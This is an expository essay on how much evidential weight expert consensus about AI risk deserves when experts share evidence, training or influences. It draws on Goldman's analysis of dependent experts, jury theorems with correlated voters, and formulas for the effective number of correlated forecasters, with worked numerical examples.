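# Correlated experts and the evidential value of consensus about AI risk

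## When agreement among experts counts as evidence

Most people who believe that a drug is safe, or that the climate is warming, believe it because experts agree. Such agreement is evidence, sometimes very strong evidence, but its strength depends on how the experts came to agree. Mathematicians and philosophers have studied this problem since 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about majority votes. It now matters for AI risk, the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People at AI companies, charitable funders and safety institutes have warned of that risk, and many of them trained together, read the same papers and know one another.

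Suppose ten organisations announce that a new battery is a fire hazard. They might each have bought their own batteries and tested them in their own laboratories, or they might all have read the same test report and found it convincing. The announcements could be identical in either case. But if they all relied on one report and its measurements came from a faulty thermometer, all ten are wrong, whereas ten separate laboratories would each have to make a mistake for all ten to be wrong.

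### Likelihood ratios

A short calculation shows the size of the difference. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. (The encyclopedia entry *Inductive Logic* gives "Bayes factor" as another name for it.) A reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the battery is a hazard, or odds of 1:4. A laboratory test comes out positive for 80% of hazardous batteries and 20% of safe ones, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 80/20, or 4. The reader multiplies her odds by this ratio, so one positive test takes her from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 50%. A second positive test, from another laboratory, takes her to 4:1, or 80%, and a third to 16:1, or about 94%. After ten positive tests, the combined ratio is $4^{10}$, a little over a million, and her odds are about 262,000 to 1.

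If the ten organisations all read one report and simply repeat its verdict, the combined ratio is still 4. She stays at 50%.

Multiplying is valid only if the results are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know the truth about the battery, one laboratory's result gives no further information about another's. Two good laboratories will usually get the same result because they are measuring the same kind of battery, so one result helps predict the other, and plain independence is the wrong requirement. Renooij (2016), in *Evidence Evaluation*, notes that people who combine pieces of evidence often just assume conditional independence. This is understandable, since the alternative is to work out how all the pieces are related.

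Most real cases fall between ten tests and one. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) work through an example in *The problem of dependency*, in which two friends, Alex and Jessie, both predict a thunderstorm for tomorrow. Each relies on a weather report that is right 80% of the time, and each is an imperfect messenger. A listener who starts at 50% goes to 68% on hearing Alex. Hearing Jessie as well takes the listener to 82% if she saw a different report, and to 76% if she saw the same one. Her prediction adds evidence even when the report is shared, because it makes it more likely that the report really did predict a storm and that Alex didn't garble it. With the same numbers, ten friends who saw ten different reports would take the listener above 99.9%. Ten friends who all saw the same report would take the listener to 80%, and adding more friends could not raise this further, because the report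 itself is right only 80% of the time.

### Would they have agreed anyway?

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, turned this into a general test. Let $X$ and $Y$ stand for the facts that two experts each believe a claim $H$. The likelihood ratio for the pair splits into two factors:

$$\frac{P(X, Y \mid H)}{P(X, Y \mid \neg H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

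The factor containing only $X$ measures how much evidence the first expert's belief provides alone. The other factor measures what the second expert adds, by comparing how likely she is to agree with her colleague when he is right with how likely she is to agree when he is wrong. For a guru's blind follower, both probabilities are 1, so the factor is 1 and the follower adds nothing, even though he believes everything the guru believes and is therefore exactly as reliable. Someone who follows the guru only 80% of the time, or 40%, also adds nothing if that percentage is the same whether the claim is true or false.

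A second expert deserves extra weight only if she has some ability to catch the first one's mistakes. Goldman describes two ways she might have it. She may have reached her belief by a separate route, such as her own experiment, or she may have listened to her colleague's reasons, thought of objections he never considered, and found that they fail. Experts who talk to each other can therefore still be worth more than one expert. This matters for AI risk because nearly everyone in the field has encountered the same few well-known arguments. A researcher's agreement counts for more if she tried to refute those arguments as she read them than if she absorbed them from colleagues.

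In *When experts disagree*, Coady replied that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it needs an illegitimate assumption. Exceptions do seem possible. A follower who chose his guru after comparing several has done some checking, so his allegiance is a sign that the guru is reliable. But the formula can account for this follower, because someone who picks gurus well is more likely to agree with a true belief than with a false one, which puts his factor above 1. The dispute is then about how many real followers choose their gurus this way.

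The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that when nobody knows how two experts are related, a reader may treat them as independent until something suggests otherwise. Goldman disagreed because people who work in the same field have very commonly been influenced by the same third expert, even if neither has influenced the other. Goldman's position seems safer for a field as small as AI safety.

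### Agreement and error correlation

None of this makes agreement suspicious in itself. Competent experts agree a lot because each of them is usually right. If two experts each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, both will be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%.

Now suppose that the second expert also errs on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, while each is still right 90% of the time. Their rate of agreement rises only from 82% to 90%, but the share of questions on which both are wrong rises from 1% to 5%. A reader who trusts the pair whenever they agree is now wrong in about 5.6% of those cases, up from about 1.2%. The difference comes from error correlation, the tendency of experts to be wrong on the same questions or in the same direction, which someone who only counted agreements could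 easily miss.

Measuring error correlation takes questions with known answers, and AI risk doesn't have one yet. That leaves indirect evidence: the same people's record on other questions, and the history of how they formed their views. The thing to look for in that history is a common cause, a shared influence that shapes several people's judgments at once. Voters in a secret ballot cannot affect one another's votes, and their errors still go together. *Jury Theorems* (2021), another encyclopedia entry, lists several reasons, among them shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even heat or noise that clouds everyone's judgment. If one juror gets the verdict wrong, that makes it likelier that the evidence was misleading, which makes it likelier that the other jurors got it wrong too. (Condorcet's theorem, on which a large majority of competent voters is almost certain to be right,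 assumes this problem away.)

Experts can agree for different reasons, and their agreement alone doesn't show which. Pilditch and colleagues give the example of two doctors who reach the same diagnosis. The doctors may have used the same test results, spoken to each other, or had similar training. The reason matters to the patient because a new test can catch a faulty result, but not an error both doctors learned in training.

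Experts can also share an error that has no single cause. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical scientists agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, when the actual cause was a bacterium. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Miller traces the mistake to several unrelated pressures. A prominent scientist had published an influential paper against the bacterial theory in 1954. Accepted physiology suggested that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive. Drug companies had little reason to support a theory that implied a single course of antibiotics would replace continuous use of antacids.

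In other cases the experts know that they don't agree. Miller cites a 1956 report by the US National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of radiation, in which leading geneticists hid major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise take over the subject and that the public would cope badly with uncertainty. Experts would probably have announced a consensus of this sort whether or not the view was true, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

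### Who agrees about AI risk, and on what

Most of the agreement about AI risk comes from three groups. The first is AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable systems. Some of their own staff call those systems dangerous. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that AI could kill everyone, and that others at all three companies then gave their own warnings. The second group is grant-makers such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which fund research on AI risk outside the companies. The third is institutes that test AI models and study their dangers. Some belong to governments, like the UK's AI Security Institute, and others are non-profits, like METR.

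Experts can agree about at least four aspects of AI risk: whether it is real, how probable it is, when it might come, and what to do about it. Consensus on one of these is not consensus on another. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and a person who puts it at 50% can both sign a statement that the risk is real. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training of AI on human feedback, spoke of "meaningful risk" of losing control "in the very near term". He was fairly definite about timing but left the probability open. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned agreed about what to do, favouring slowing or stopping frontier development. One researcher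 could hold that view because of job losses or cyberattacks while thinking extinction very unlikely, and another could think extinction quite likely but oppose a slowdown as unenforceable.

Agreement about what to do is also harder to interpret as evidence, since it depends on values as well as facts. The mathematics of group accuracy applies only to judgments that can be correct or incorrect, and *Jury Theorems* acknowledges that it is controversial whether values can be. Ten people may all want a pause because they share a forecast or because they share an attitude to risk.

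Keeping the claims apart also helps in judging whether experts have copied one another. In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Dellsén argues that a 97% consensus can be stronger evidence than a unanimous one. If nearly all experts uncritically adopted the majority view, they would agree almost totally, so a little dissent counts against this kind of groupthink. He has argued elsewhere that disagreement on neighbouring questions helps in a similar way. If so, disagreement about dates and remedies among people who believe in AI risk is mildly reassuring, because people who merely copied one another would have copied the dates too. But members of a school of thought can argue about details for decades without anyone re-examining their shared premise.

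### What discounting does, and to whom

The reader who took the ten battery announcements for ten tests was almost certain of the hazard. When she learns that they all came from one report, she drops to 50%. When she then learns that someone invented the report, she drops to 20%, her belief before she heard any announcement. She has no reason to go lower. For that she would need evidence with a likelihood ratio under 1, such as a sign that the organisations were more likely to raise the alarm about safe batteries than about dangerous ones. Similarly, learning that AI researchers all got their worries from the same few authors would be a reason to give less weight to the number of worried researchers. It would not be a reason to think AI safe, and it would not change how good the authors' arguments are.

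Sceptics of AI risk also agree with one another, and their agreement needs the same discount. Scientists have collectively accepted false claims and rejected true ones. Dellsén mentions the French physicists who accepted N-rays, a form of radiation that doesn't exist, and the early twentieth-century geologists who rejected continental drift. A sceptical consensus may come from shared training in machine learning, shared memories of earlier predictions that failed, or employers who would lose money if governments restricted AI. Conclusions can reflect such interests. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors and only 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Some of that gap might arise because companies sponsor the more promising drugs. Still, it gives readers reason to ask about shares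 and salaries on one side of the AI dispute and grants on the other, since researchers who study a danger for a living also have an interest in finding it.

Applying the same test to both camps can give different results. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 AI researchers backed an extinction warning and the Pentagon rejected it. Counting the people on each side would settle little, because ten officials who repeat one department's position amount to one source, as do ten researchers who repeat one colleague's. On Goldman's analysis, the weight of each side depends on how reliable its members are and how independent they are of one another, so a small group can outweigh a large one. His example is that creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary biologists by outnumbering them.

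## Jury theorems when voters share evidence

Condorcet's theorem is about a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It makes two assumptions. Every voter has the same competence $p$, the probability of judging the question correctly, and $p$ is above one half. The voters are also conditionally independent given the truth, as the ten separate battery tests were. It follows that a majority is more likely to be right than any single member, that its accuracy rises as the group grows, and that this accuracy approaches certainty as the number of voters goes to infinity. For an odd number $n$ of voters (which rules out ties), the accuracy is

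$$P(\text{majority correct}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each voter has a competence of 0.6, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98% of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate that the majority in a group of 100,000 would be wrong less than once in a billion votes, even if each voter had a competence of only 0.51.

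The proof that accuracy approaches 1 uses the law of large numbers. Each vote is like the toss of a coin that lands on "correct" with probability $p$, so the share of correct votes has an average of $p$ and a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can stray far from its average, then gives

$$P\left(\text{share correct} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\right) \le \frac{p(1-p)}{n\,(p-\frac{1}{2})^2}$$

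For $p = 0.6$ the right-hand side is $24/n$. This bound is crude, since it gives 101 voters a 24% chance of error when the actual chance is about 2%, but it shrinks to zero, which is enough for the proof. Accuracy also rises with each pair of voters added. Two extra voters can change the result only if the group was split by a single vote and both of them side with the minority, and competent voters correct a wrong majority in this way more often than they overturn a right one.

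In jury theorems, competence puts the expected share of correct votes above one half, and independence makes the actual share tend toward the expected share as the number of voters grows. The independence assumption is the problem when voters share evidence.

### Isolated voters can share a mistake

Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks a group of economic advisers, late in 2007, whether a recession is imminent. The government stops them from communicating and adopts the majority view. The advisers still read the same public figures, and if those figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will get the answer wrong. The advisers may also share a theory, such as the assumption that the prices of certain credit default swaps (contracts that insure against a borrower's default) are largely independent of one another. Shared figures or a shared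 theory could lead them all to the same wrong answer even though they never influenced one another.

Some numbers make this easier to see. Suppose that the shared evidence is sound with probability 0.8 and misleading with probability 0.2. Each adviser is right with probability 0.7 if the evidence is sound and 0.3 if it misleads. An adviser's average competence is then

$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62$$

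Now suppose the government learns that one adviser was wrong. Advisers are wrong more often when the evidence misleads, so the probability that it misleads rises from 20% to $0.2 \times 0.7 / 0.38$, or about 37%. The probability that the next adviser is right falls from 62% to about 55%. The correlation between two advisers' being right is the variance of their competence across the two kinds of evidence, divided by the variance of a single vote:

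$$\rho = \frac{0.8 \times 0.2 \times (0.7 - 0.3)^2}{0.62 \times 0.38} = \frac{0.0256}{0.2356} \approx 0.11$$

A correlation of 0 would mean independence, and a correlation of 1 would mean that the advisers were always right or wrong together. A value of 0.11 looks small enough to ignore, but it has a large effect on big groups:

| Number of advisers | Majority right, if independent | Majority right, if they share evidence |
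|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 11 | 80% | 75% |
| 101 | 99% | 80% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 80% |

A large majority is almost certain to be right when the evidence is sound and almost certain to be wrong when it misleads. More advisers make both outcomes more certain, so the group's accuracy approaches 80%, the probability that the evidence is sound, but can never exceed it.

Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, proved a general version of this result. In their model the truth influences votes only through a shared body of evidence, whereas in Condorcet's it influences each vote directly. Jurors can overlook parts of the evidence or read it differently, but they cannot bring in anything from outside it. Each possible body of evidence has an ideal interpretation, the verdict that the best possible judge would draw from it, and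 each juror reaches that verdict with probability above one half. Once the evidence is fixed the jurors are independent, so by the law of large numbers the majority verdict converges on the ideal verdict as the jury grows. The majority's accuracy therefore converges on the probability that the ideal verdict is true. For example, if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, the best possible judge may convict, in which case adding jurors makes the majority more likely to convict too.

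### What eleven unanimous experts are worth

The same numbers show how much a reader should believe a unanimous group. Let the reader start at 50%, and let the evidence be as likely to mislead if the claim is true as if it is false. Eleven experts all say that the claim is true. If the reader takes them for independent judges with a competence of 0.62, each contributes a likelihood ratio of $0.62/0.38$, and together they give

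$$\left(\frac{0.62}{0.38}\right)^{11} \approx 218$$

which takes her to 99.5%. If they share their evidence, the ratio is instead

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.7^{11} + 0.2 \times 0.3^{11}}{0.8 \times 0.3^{11} + 0.2 \times 0.7^{11}} \approx 4$$

which takes her to 80%. Her chance of being wrong is 20%, when she thought it was half of one percent.

Five unanimous experts would already have taken her to 79%, one percentage point less than if all eleven had agreed. A vote of eight to three would also have taken her to 79%, because only the margin matters in this model.

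In their 2004 version, Dietrich and List point out that if a criminal conviction requires a high enough probability of guilt, there may be no jury large enough to reach it. They suggest that many expert panels have the same problem. In the example, a reader who wants to be 95% sure needs a likelihood ratio of 19, but adding more people who have looked at the same evidence can't raise the ratio above 4. She needs other evidence to get further.

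### Competent on which questions?

Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters are competent and independent. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, explained why the two assumptions can't be justified together. The advisers' 62% accuracy is an average over many questions, some with sound evidence and some with misleading evidence. Averaging over questions supports the competence assumption, but the advisers' votes are then not independent. Their votes are independent on a single question once its evidence is fixed, but their accuracy on that question is either 70% or 30%, so we no longer know whether they are competent.

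Suppose that 90% of the researchers in a field give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. Their average competence on that question is either 90% or 10%, and we can't tell which without knowing the answer. Dietrich thinks it may even be harder to find out whether the voters are competent on a particular question than to find out the truth directly. A good record on other questions helps, because it suggests that misleading evidence is rare in the field, but only if the new question is of the same kind. For example, economists who had correctly predicted several ordinary recessions could still have been badly wrong in 2007.

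It is also not enough for voters to be competent on average. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a group that faces easy and difficult questions equally often. Each member is right with probability 0.99 on easy questions and 0.49 on difficult ones, an average of 0.74. If the group is very large, its majority is nearly always right on the easy questions and nearly always wrong on the difficult ones. It is therefore right only about half the time, which makes it less reliable than a single member. With 101 members, the majority is still right about 71% of the time, and it takes around 10,000 members to bring this down to 51%.

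Their own theorem excludes such cases with a weaker assumption than Condorcet's, which *Jury Theorems* calls "tendency to competence". For any margin, competence must exceed one half by that margin at least as often as it falls short by it. The advisers with 0.7 and 0.3 pass, because 0.7 is the more frequent value. The group with 0.99 and 0.49 fails, because its competence is often 0.49 and never 0.51. If the assumption holds, and the voters are independent once all their common causes are fixed, then larger groups are more accurate than smaller ones, and their accuracy converges on

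$$P(\text{competence} > \tfrac{1}{2}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{competence} = \tfrac{1}{2})$$

A very large group is therefore about as reliable as the evidence and other circumstances its members share. Larger groups still do better, as Condorcet concluded, but his claim that a large enough group is infallible no longer holds.

This limit differs from the one in Dietrich and List's model in a way that matters in practice. Dietrich and List's jurors fail because the evidence would mislead even an ideal judge, and only new evidence can help them. Dietrich and Spiekermann's voters may also fail because they share a bad theory, or because a hot room has given them all headaches. Education or discussion could then turn a difficult question into an easy one. For example, an outsider can raise the limit without new data by pointing out a flaw in an argument that the whole field accepts.

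### Leaders, correlations and networks

A prominent colleague can be a common cause just as a report can. In a model that Boland, Proschan and Tong published in 1989, each voter adopts an opinion leader's answer with probability $\pi$ and otherwise relies on private judgment. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, translates this influence into ordinary statistical measures. If the leader and the voters are equally competent, the correlation between any two voters is simply

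$$\rho = \pi^2$$

so voters who follow the leader 30% of the time have a correlation of only 0.09.

Whether that much influence is harmful depends on a threshold. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right with probability $p(1-\pi)$. For a competence of 0.6, this stays above one half as long as $\pi$ is below one sixth, and the majority in a large enough group then almost always outvotes the leader when the leader is wrong. If $\pi$ is above one sixth, the majority in a large group almost always repeats the leader's mistakes, and its accuracy converges to the leader's 60% as the group grows. A $\pi$ of one sixth corresponds to a correlation between voters of less than 0.03. Voters who follow the leader one time in five are above the threshold, so the majority vote of a million of them is no more accurate than the leader alone.

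Influence can also make a majority more accurate. A majority of eleven independent voters, each with a competence of 0.6, is right 75% of the time, but if they all copied a leader with a competence of 0.9, they would be right 90% of the time. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, describe a 2024 model by Mulligan in which a leader's influence makes voters both more competent and more dependent on one another. In that model, some influence can help, but unlimited influence is never best.

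Other authors have asked how much correlation a group can tolerate whatever its source. Ladha showed in 1992 that Condorcet's limit survives if the average correlation is small enough. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, treats that result as a special case of a broader one, which covers questions with many answers and several voting rules besides majority rule. The reason is visible in the variance of the share of correct votes, which for equally competent voters with an average correlation of $\rho$ is

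$$p(1-p)\left[\frac{1}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\rho\right]$$

As the group grows, the part with $1/n$ vanishes and the part with $\rho$ remains. (The same formula gives the effective number of experts, the subject of the next section.) Pivato's condition is that the average covariance between votes, which is the correlation times the variance of a vote, must shrink towards zero as people join. This happens if each person shares influences with a few close colleagues and the group grows by adding separate circles of colleagues. It also happens if people discuss the question by repeatedly averaging their neighbours' opinions, so long as nobody has too much influence on the result. It doesn't happen if every newcomer reads the same report as everyone else. So when a new laboratory or institute joins a field like AI safety, it matters whether its staff bring their own sources.

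Pivato's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the correlation between voters can be a poor guide to the majority's accuracy. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) cites work by Kaniovski showing that groups with the same competence and the same pairwise correlations can have very different majority accuracies. For example, the advisers' competence of 0.62 and correlation of 0.11 are compatible with at least three different limits. If the correlation comes from sound or misleading evidence as described above, the limit is 80%. If it comes from an equally competent opinion leader whom each voter follows a third of the time, the limit is 62%. If the voters' competence is 0.51 on two thirds of questions and 0.85 on the rest, their average competence and correlation are about the same as before, but the limit is 100% because their competence is always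 above one half. Even a reader who knew the correlation among AI researchers would therefore need to know what produced it.

Even small correlated groups can do worse than one person. Kaniovski and Zaigraev use a model in which every pair of jurors is equally correlated and there are no higher-order correlations. In this model, three jurors who are each right 60% of the time, with a correlation of 0.4, reach the right verdict 59% of the time. In their new work, competence and consensus develop together, so jurors learn but also grow more alike. With their standard settings, juries of three or five end up less accurate than one person learning alone, and only juries of seven or more can do better.

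Opinions usually spread through many acquaintances, not from one leader. Braha and de Aguiar (2025), in *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, model voters who repeatedly copy a randomly chosen acquaintance, alongside a few committed people who never change their minds. Suppose everyone is connected to everyone, with three people committed to the right answer and two to the wrong one. An ordinary voter is then right 60% of the time in the long run. The majority is right more often, but its accuracy approaches only about 69% as the number of ordinary voters grows without limit. With thirty people committed to the right answer and twenty to the wrong one, the limit is about 92%. The committed people are the only source of information in this model, so adding ordinary voters cannot make up for having few committed ones.

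The 2026 version adds voters who sometimes do the opposite of what they see, and compares several shapes of network. In simulations, correlations were stronger and majorities less accurate in networks with a few very well-connected members than in networks where people mostly dealt with near neighbours. In every network, though, the majority would have been more accurate if the ordinary voters had listened only to the committed people and ignored one another. This is weaker evidence against discussion than it seems, because these voters exchange opinions but not reasons, and so cannot notice when an argument is bad.

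### How well the theorems fit AI risk

Jury theorems require a question with a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. "Will AI have caused human extinction by 2100?" meets this requirement, but experts rarely answer it with yes or no. They give probabilities, and if one expert says 5% and another says 20%, the outcome will not show either of them to be simply right or wrong. Asking whether the risk is above 10% would turn these estimates into votes, but a different cut-off might reverse the majority.

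*Jury Theorems* describes a version of the jury theorem for numerical estimates, in which the average of many independent estimates converges on the true value. The result requires each estimate to be correct in expectation, an assumption *Jury Theorems* calls suspicious. If one popular argument leads everyone to overestimate a quantity by ten points, the average of a million estimates is also ten points too high.

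Very specific claims raise a further problem. The entry's example is a panel of climate experts considering whether temperatures will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees. Even good experts would probably fail to endorse that claim if it were true, because the evidence would fit nearby figures about as well. Similarly, suppose an expert would endorse a forecast that AI will escape human control in a particular year 30% of the time if it were true and 2% of the time if it were false. Most experts would then reject a true forecast, but a single endorsement would still have a likelihood ratio of 15. Considering only whether a majority endorses such a claim therefore discards most of the information.

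Most of the theorems also assume that voters are equally competent, which AI experts surely are not. Adding weaker judges can make a majority less accurate. An expert with competence 0.9 does better alone than in a vote with two colleagues at 0.6, where the majority is right 79% of the time. If the judges are independent and their competence is known, the best rule weights each vote by the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the voter's competence, and the expert at 0.9 then outweighs five colleagues at 0.6. But nobody can calculate these figures for AI risk while there are no questions about it with known answers.

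The most basic difficulty is that today's evidence, even taken together, may not be enough to determine the truth. Whether AI causes a catastrophe may depend on technical discoveries and political decisions that nobody has made yet, whereas a mathematical conjecture is already true or false and can in principle be settled by a proof. In the worked example's terms, the probability that today's evidence points to the right answer could be well below 0.8, and there is no agreed way to measure it.

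*Jury Theorems* allows for one situation in which a growing group might approach certainty, where each new member creates evidence instead of interpreting existing evidence. Doctors who each run their own test on a patient come close to this, although something unusual in the patient's physiology could spoil every test at once. Researchers who run new experiments on AI models are in a similar position. Their results can go well beyond the arguments the field already shares, but they all test present-day models, so the experiments could all mislead together if later systems differ in some important way.

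## How many independent experts a correlated group is worth

Shared error is easier to measure in estimates than in votes, because an estimate can miss by a little or a lot, while a vote is just right or wrong. Suppose twenty engineers estimate the temperature at which a battery catches fire, and each engineer's error averages zero with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. If the errors are independent, the overestimates and underestimates largely cancel, and the average of the twenty estimates is typically off by about 2 degrees. If the engineers all learned the same bad rule of thumb, averaging removes less of the error.

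The effective number of experts measures this loss. It is the number of independent experts who would give as much information as the correlated group.

### Deriving the formula

Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of each engineer's error and $r$ the correlation between the errors of any two engineers. To get the variance of the average of $n$ estimates, add up the $n$ variances and the $n(n-1)$ covariances between different engineers, and divide by $n^2$:

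$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\,r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1 + (n-1)r]$$

The average of $m$ independent estimates has a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

As the group grows, this approaches $1/r$.

| Error correlation | 5 experts | 20 experts | 100 experts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
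| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The variance of the average can be written as $r\sigma^2 + (1-r)\sigma^2/n$. As with votes, only the second part, which comes from private error, shrinks as $n$ grows, so the variance never falls below $r\sigma^2$. Averaging two experts removes half of the private part, averaging three removes two thirds and averaging twenty removes 95%, whatever the correlation. This may explain why researchers have given different advice about how many forecasters to consult. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, cites Hogarth's recommendation of between 6 and 20, but also a study by Libby and Blashfield in which the first two or three forecasts brought most of the improvement, and the formula is consistent with both.

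Shared error is also hard to see, because it moves all the estimates together. Gaba, in *Question the Consensus of Experts*, says that ten similar experts may give only as much information as two or three independent ones, which would mean a correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.4. He adds that the spread of their predictions can make the uncertainty look much too small. If the twenty engineers' errors have a correlation of 0.7, the standard deviation across their estimates will typically be only 5.5 degrees. Someone who treated the estimates as independent would divide this by $\sqrt{20}$ and conclude that the average had a standard error of about 1.2 degrees, when it is actually 8.5 degrees.

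### The normal model

The formula assumes that the experts are equally accurate and equally correlated. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, developed a more general model, in which the experts' errors follow a joint normal distribution. If $\Sigma$ is the table of variances and covariances of their errors, and $u$ is a column of ones, the best weights for the experts' estimates are

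$$w = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}u}{u'\,\Sigma^{-1}u}$$

and, for a reader with no other information, the combined estimate has a variance of $1/(u'\,\Sigma^{-1}u)$. With equal variances and equal correlations, all the weights are equal and the variance is the one derived above.

Winkler found that the result was quite sensitive to the degree of dependence. Twenty experts are worth twenty independent ones if their errors are uncorrelated, about ten if the correlation is 0.05, and about seven if it is 0.1. Few people looking at a field from outside could tell these correlations apart.

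Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, used the normal model to calculate upper bounds on what dependent sources can provide, and called the bounds "remarkably low". They also showed how quickly the value of each additional source can fall. At a correlation of 0.4, for example, the second expert adds the equivalent of 0.43 of an independent expert, the third 0.24, the fourth 0.15 and the twentieth less than 0.01. To a decision-maker, even unlimited experts of this kind can be worth considerably less than knowing the answer. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, found it surprising that an additional correlated expert usually adds very little, and looked for a more intuitive explanation.

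Clemen describes a test he and Guerard ran on forecasts of gross national product. For the current quarter, adding one econometric model's forecast to a simple extrapolation was worthwhile, but adding a second apparently was not.

### Experts from outside the cluster

In most fields, the errors of some experts are more strongly correlated than those of others. If ten experts from one school of thought have error correlations of 0.7 with one another, together they are worth 1.370 independent experts. An eleventh member would raise this to 1.375, and an unlimited number of further members would raise it to only 1.43. Adding instead an equally accurate outsider whose errors are uncorrelated with theirs would raise it to 2.37. Even if the outsider's error variance were twice as large, the total would rise to 1.87, which is more than any number of additional members could achieve.

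A more realistic outsider would share some errors with the school. Suppose the outsider's errors have a correlation of 0.2 with each insider's. The best weights are then 40% for the outsider and 6% for each of the ten insiders, which makes the group of eleven worth 1.93 independent experts. A simple average, which gives the outsider only one eleventh of the weight, is worth 1.55.

*Optimal Forecasting Groups* considers forecasters of different types, where people of the same type make more similar errors than people of different types. In a small group the most accurate type should be in the majority, but in a large group the type whose members' errors covary least should dominate. For instance, suppose one type has an error variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 between members, and another has a variance of 1.5 and a covariance of 0.2. Two forecasters of the first type do better than two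 of the second, but with three or more of each the second type does better, because more of its error is private to each forecaster and averages out.

These calculations take the correlations as known. Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, tested what happens when people have to estimate them. They combined economic growth forecasts from four leading American econometric models, using data from 1971 to 1982. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.82 to 0.96. When Clemen and Winkler estimated the weights from past errors, the results were often poor and sometimes absurd. In one case, they used only five past quarters, and the supposedly optimal combination was −9.0%, although the four forecasts lay between 3.3% and 8.5% and actual growth was 6.8%. When they used twenty past quarters, the simple average had a mean squared error about 18% lower over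 the whole test than the combination based on estimated correlations. A version that assumed the errors were independent did nearly as well as the simple average.

Correlation can often be ignored when choosing the weights, since badly estimated weights can do more harm than equal ones, but it can't be ignored when deciding how confident to be. Four forecasts with error correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 are worth only 1.0 to 1.2 independent forecasts, and someone who counted them as four would be far too confident in their average. Clemen and Winkler also suggest a compromise for forecasters of different types, which is to treat them as interchangeable only within each type. In the example of the ten insiders, a reader could average the insiders first and then give that average and the outsider equal weight. The result is worth 1.88 independent experts, close to the best possible 1.93, and doesn't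 require estimating any correlations.

The absurd combinations came from negative weights, which are sometimes correct. Suppose that one forecaster has an error variance of 1 and another a variance of 4, with a correlation of 0.9. The second tends to make the same mistakes as the first, but larger. If the first predicts growth of 3% and the second 4%, the first is probably too high as well, so the best combination gives the second a negative weight and predicts about 2.4%. This pair is worth 1.84 independent forecasters as good as the first, while an independent pair with the same variances would be worth only 1.25. Correlation can therefore add information if the reader knows the variances and the correlation accurately.

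### Overlapping information

Experts' errors are often correlated because the experts have seen some of the same evidence. Zeckhauser (1968), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, considered people whose experience partly overlaps, when nobody can identify the shared part. Clemen (1987) studied the same problem in a paper with the same title, and found that this dependence affects the combined judgment in some surprising ways.

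Averaging the reports of experts who share evidence can waste information. Suppose two engineers have each seen ten battery tests, five of them the same, so that together they have seen fifteen. Each reports the average of her ten results. The correlation between their errors is 0.5, so by the formula the average of the two reports is worth 1.33 independent engineers, or about thirteen tests. It is worth less than fifteen because it counts each shared test twice. The engineers could recover the lost information by comparing their lists and counting each test once.

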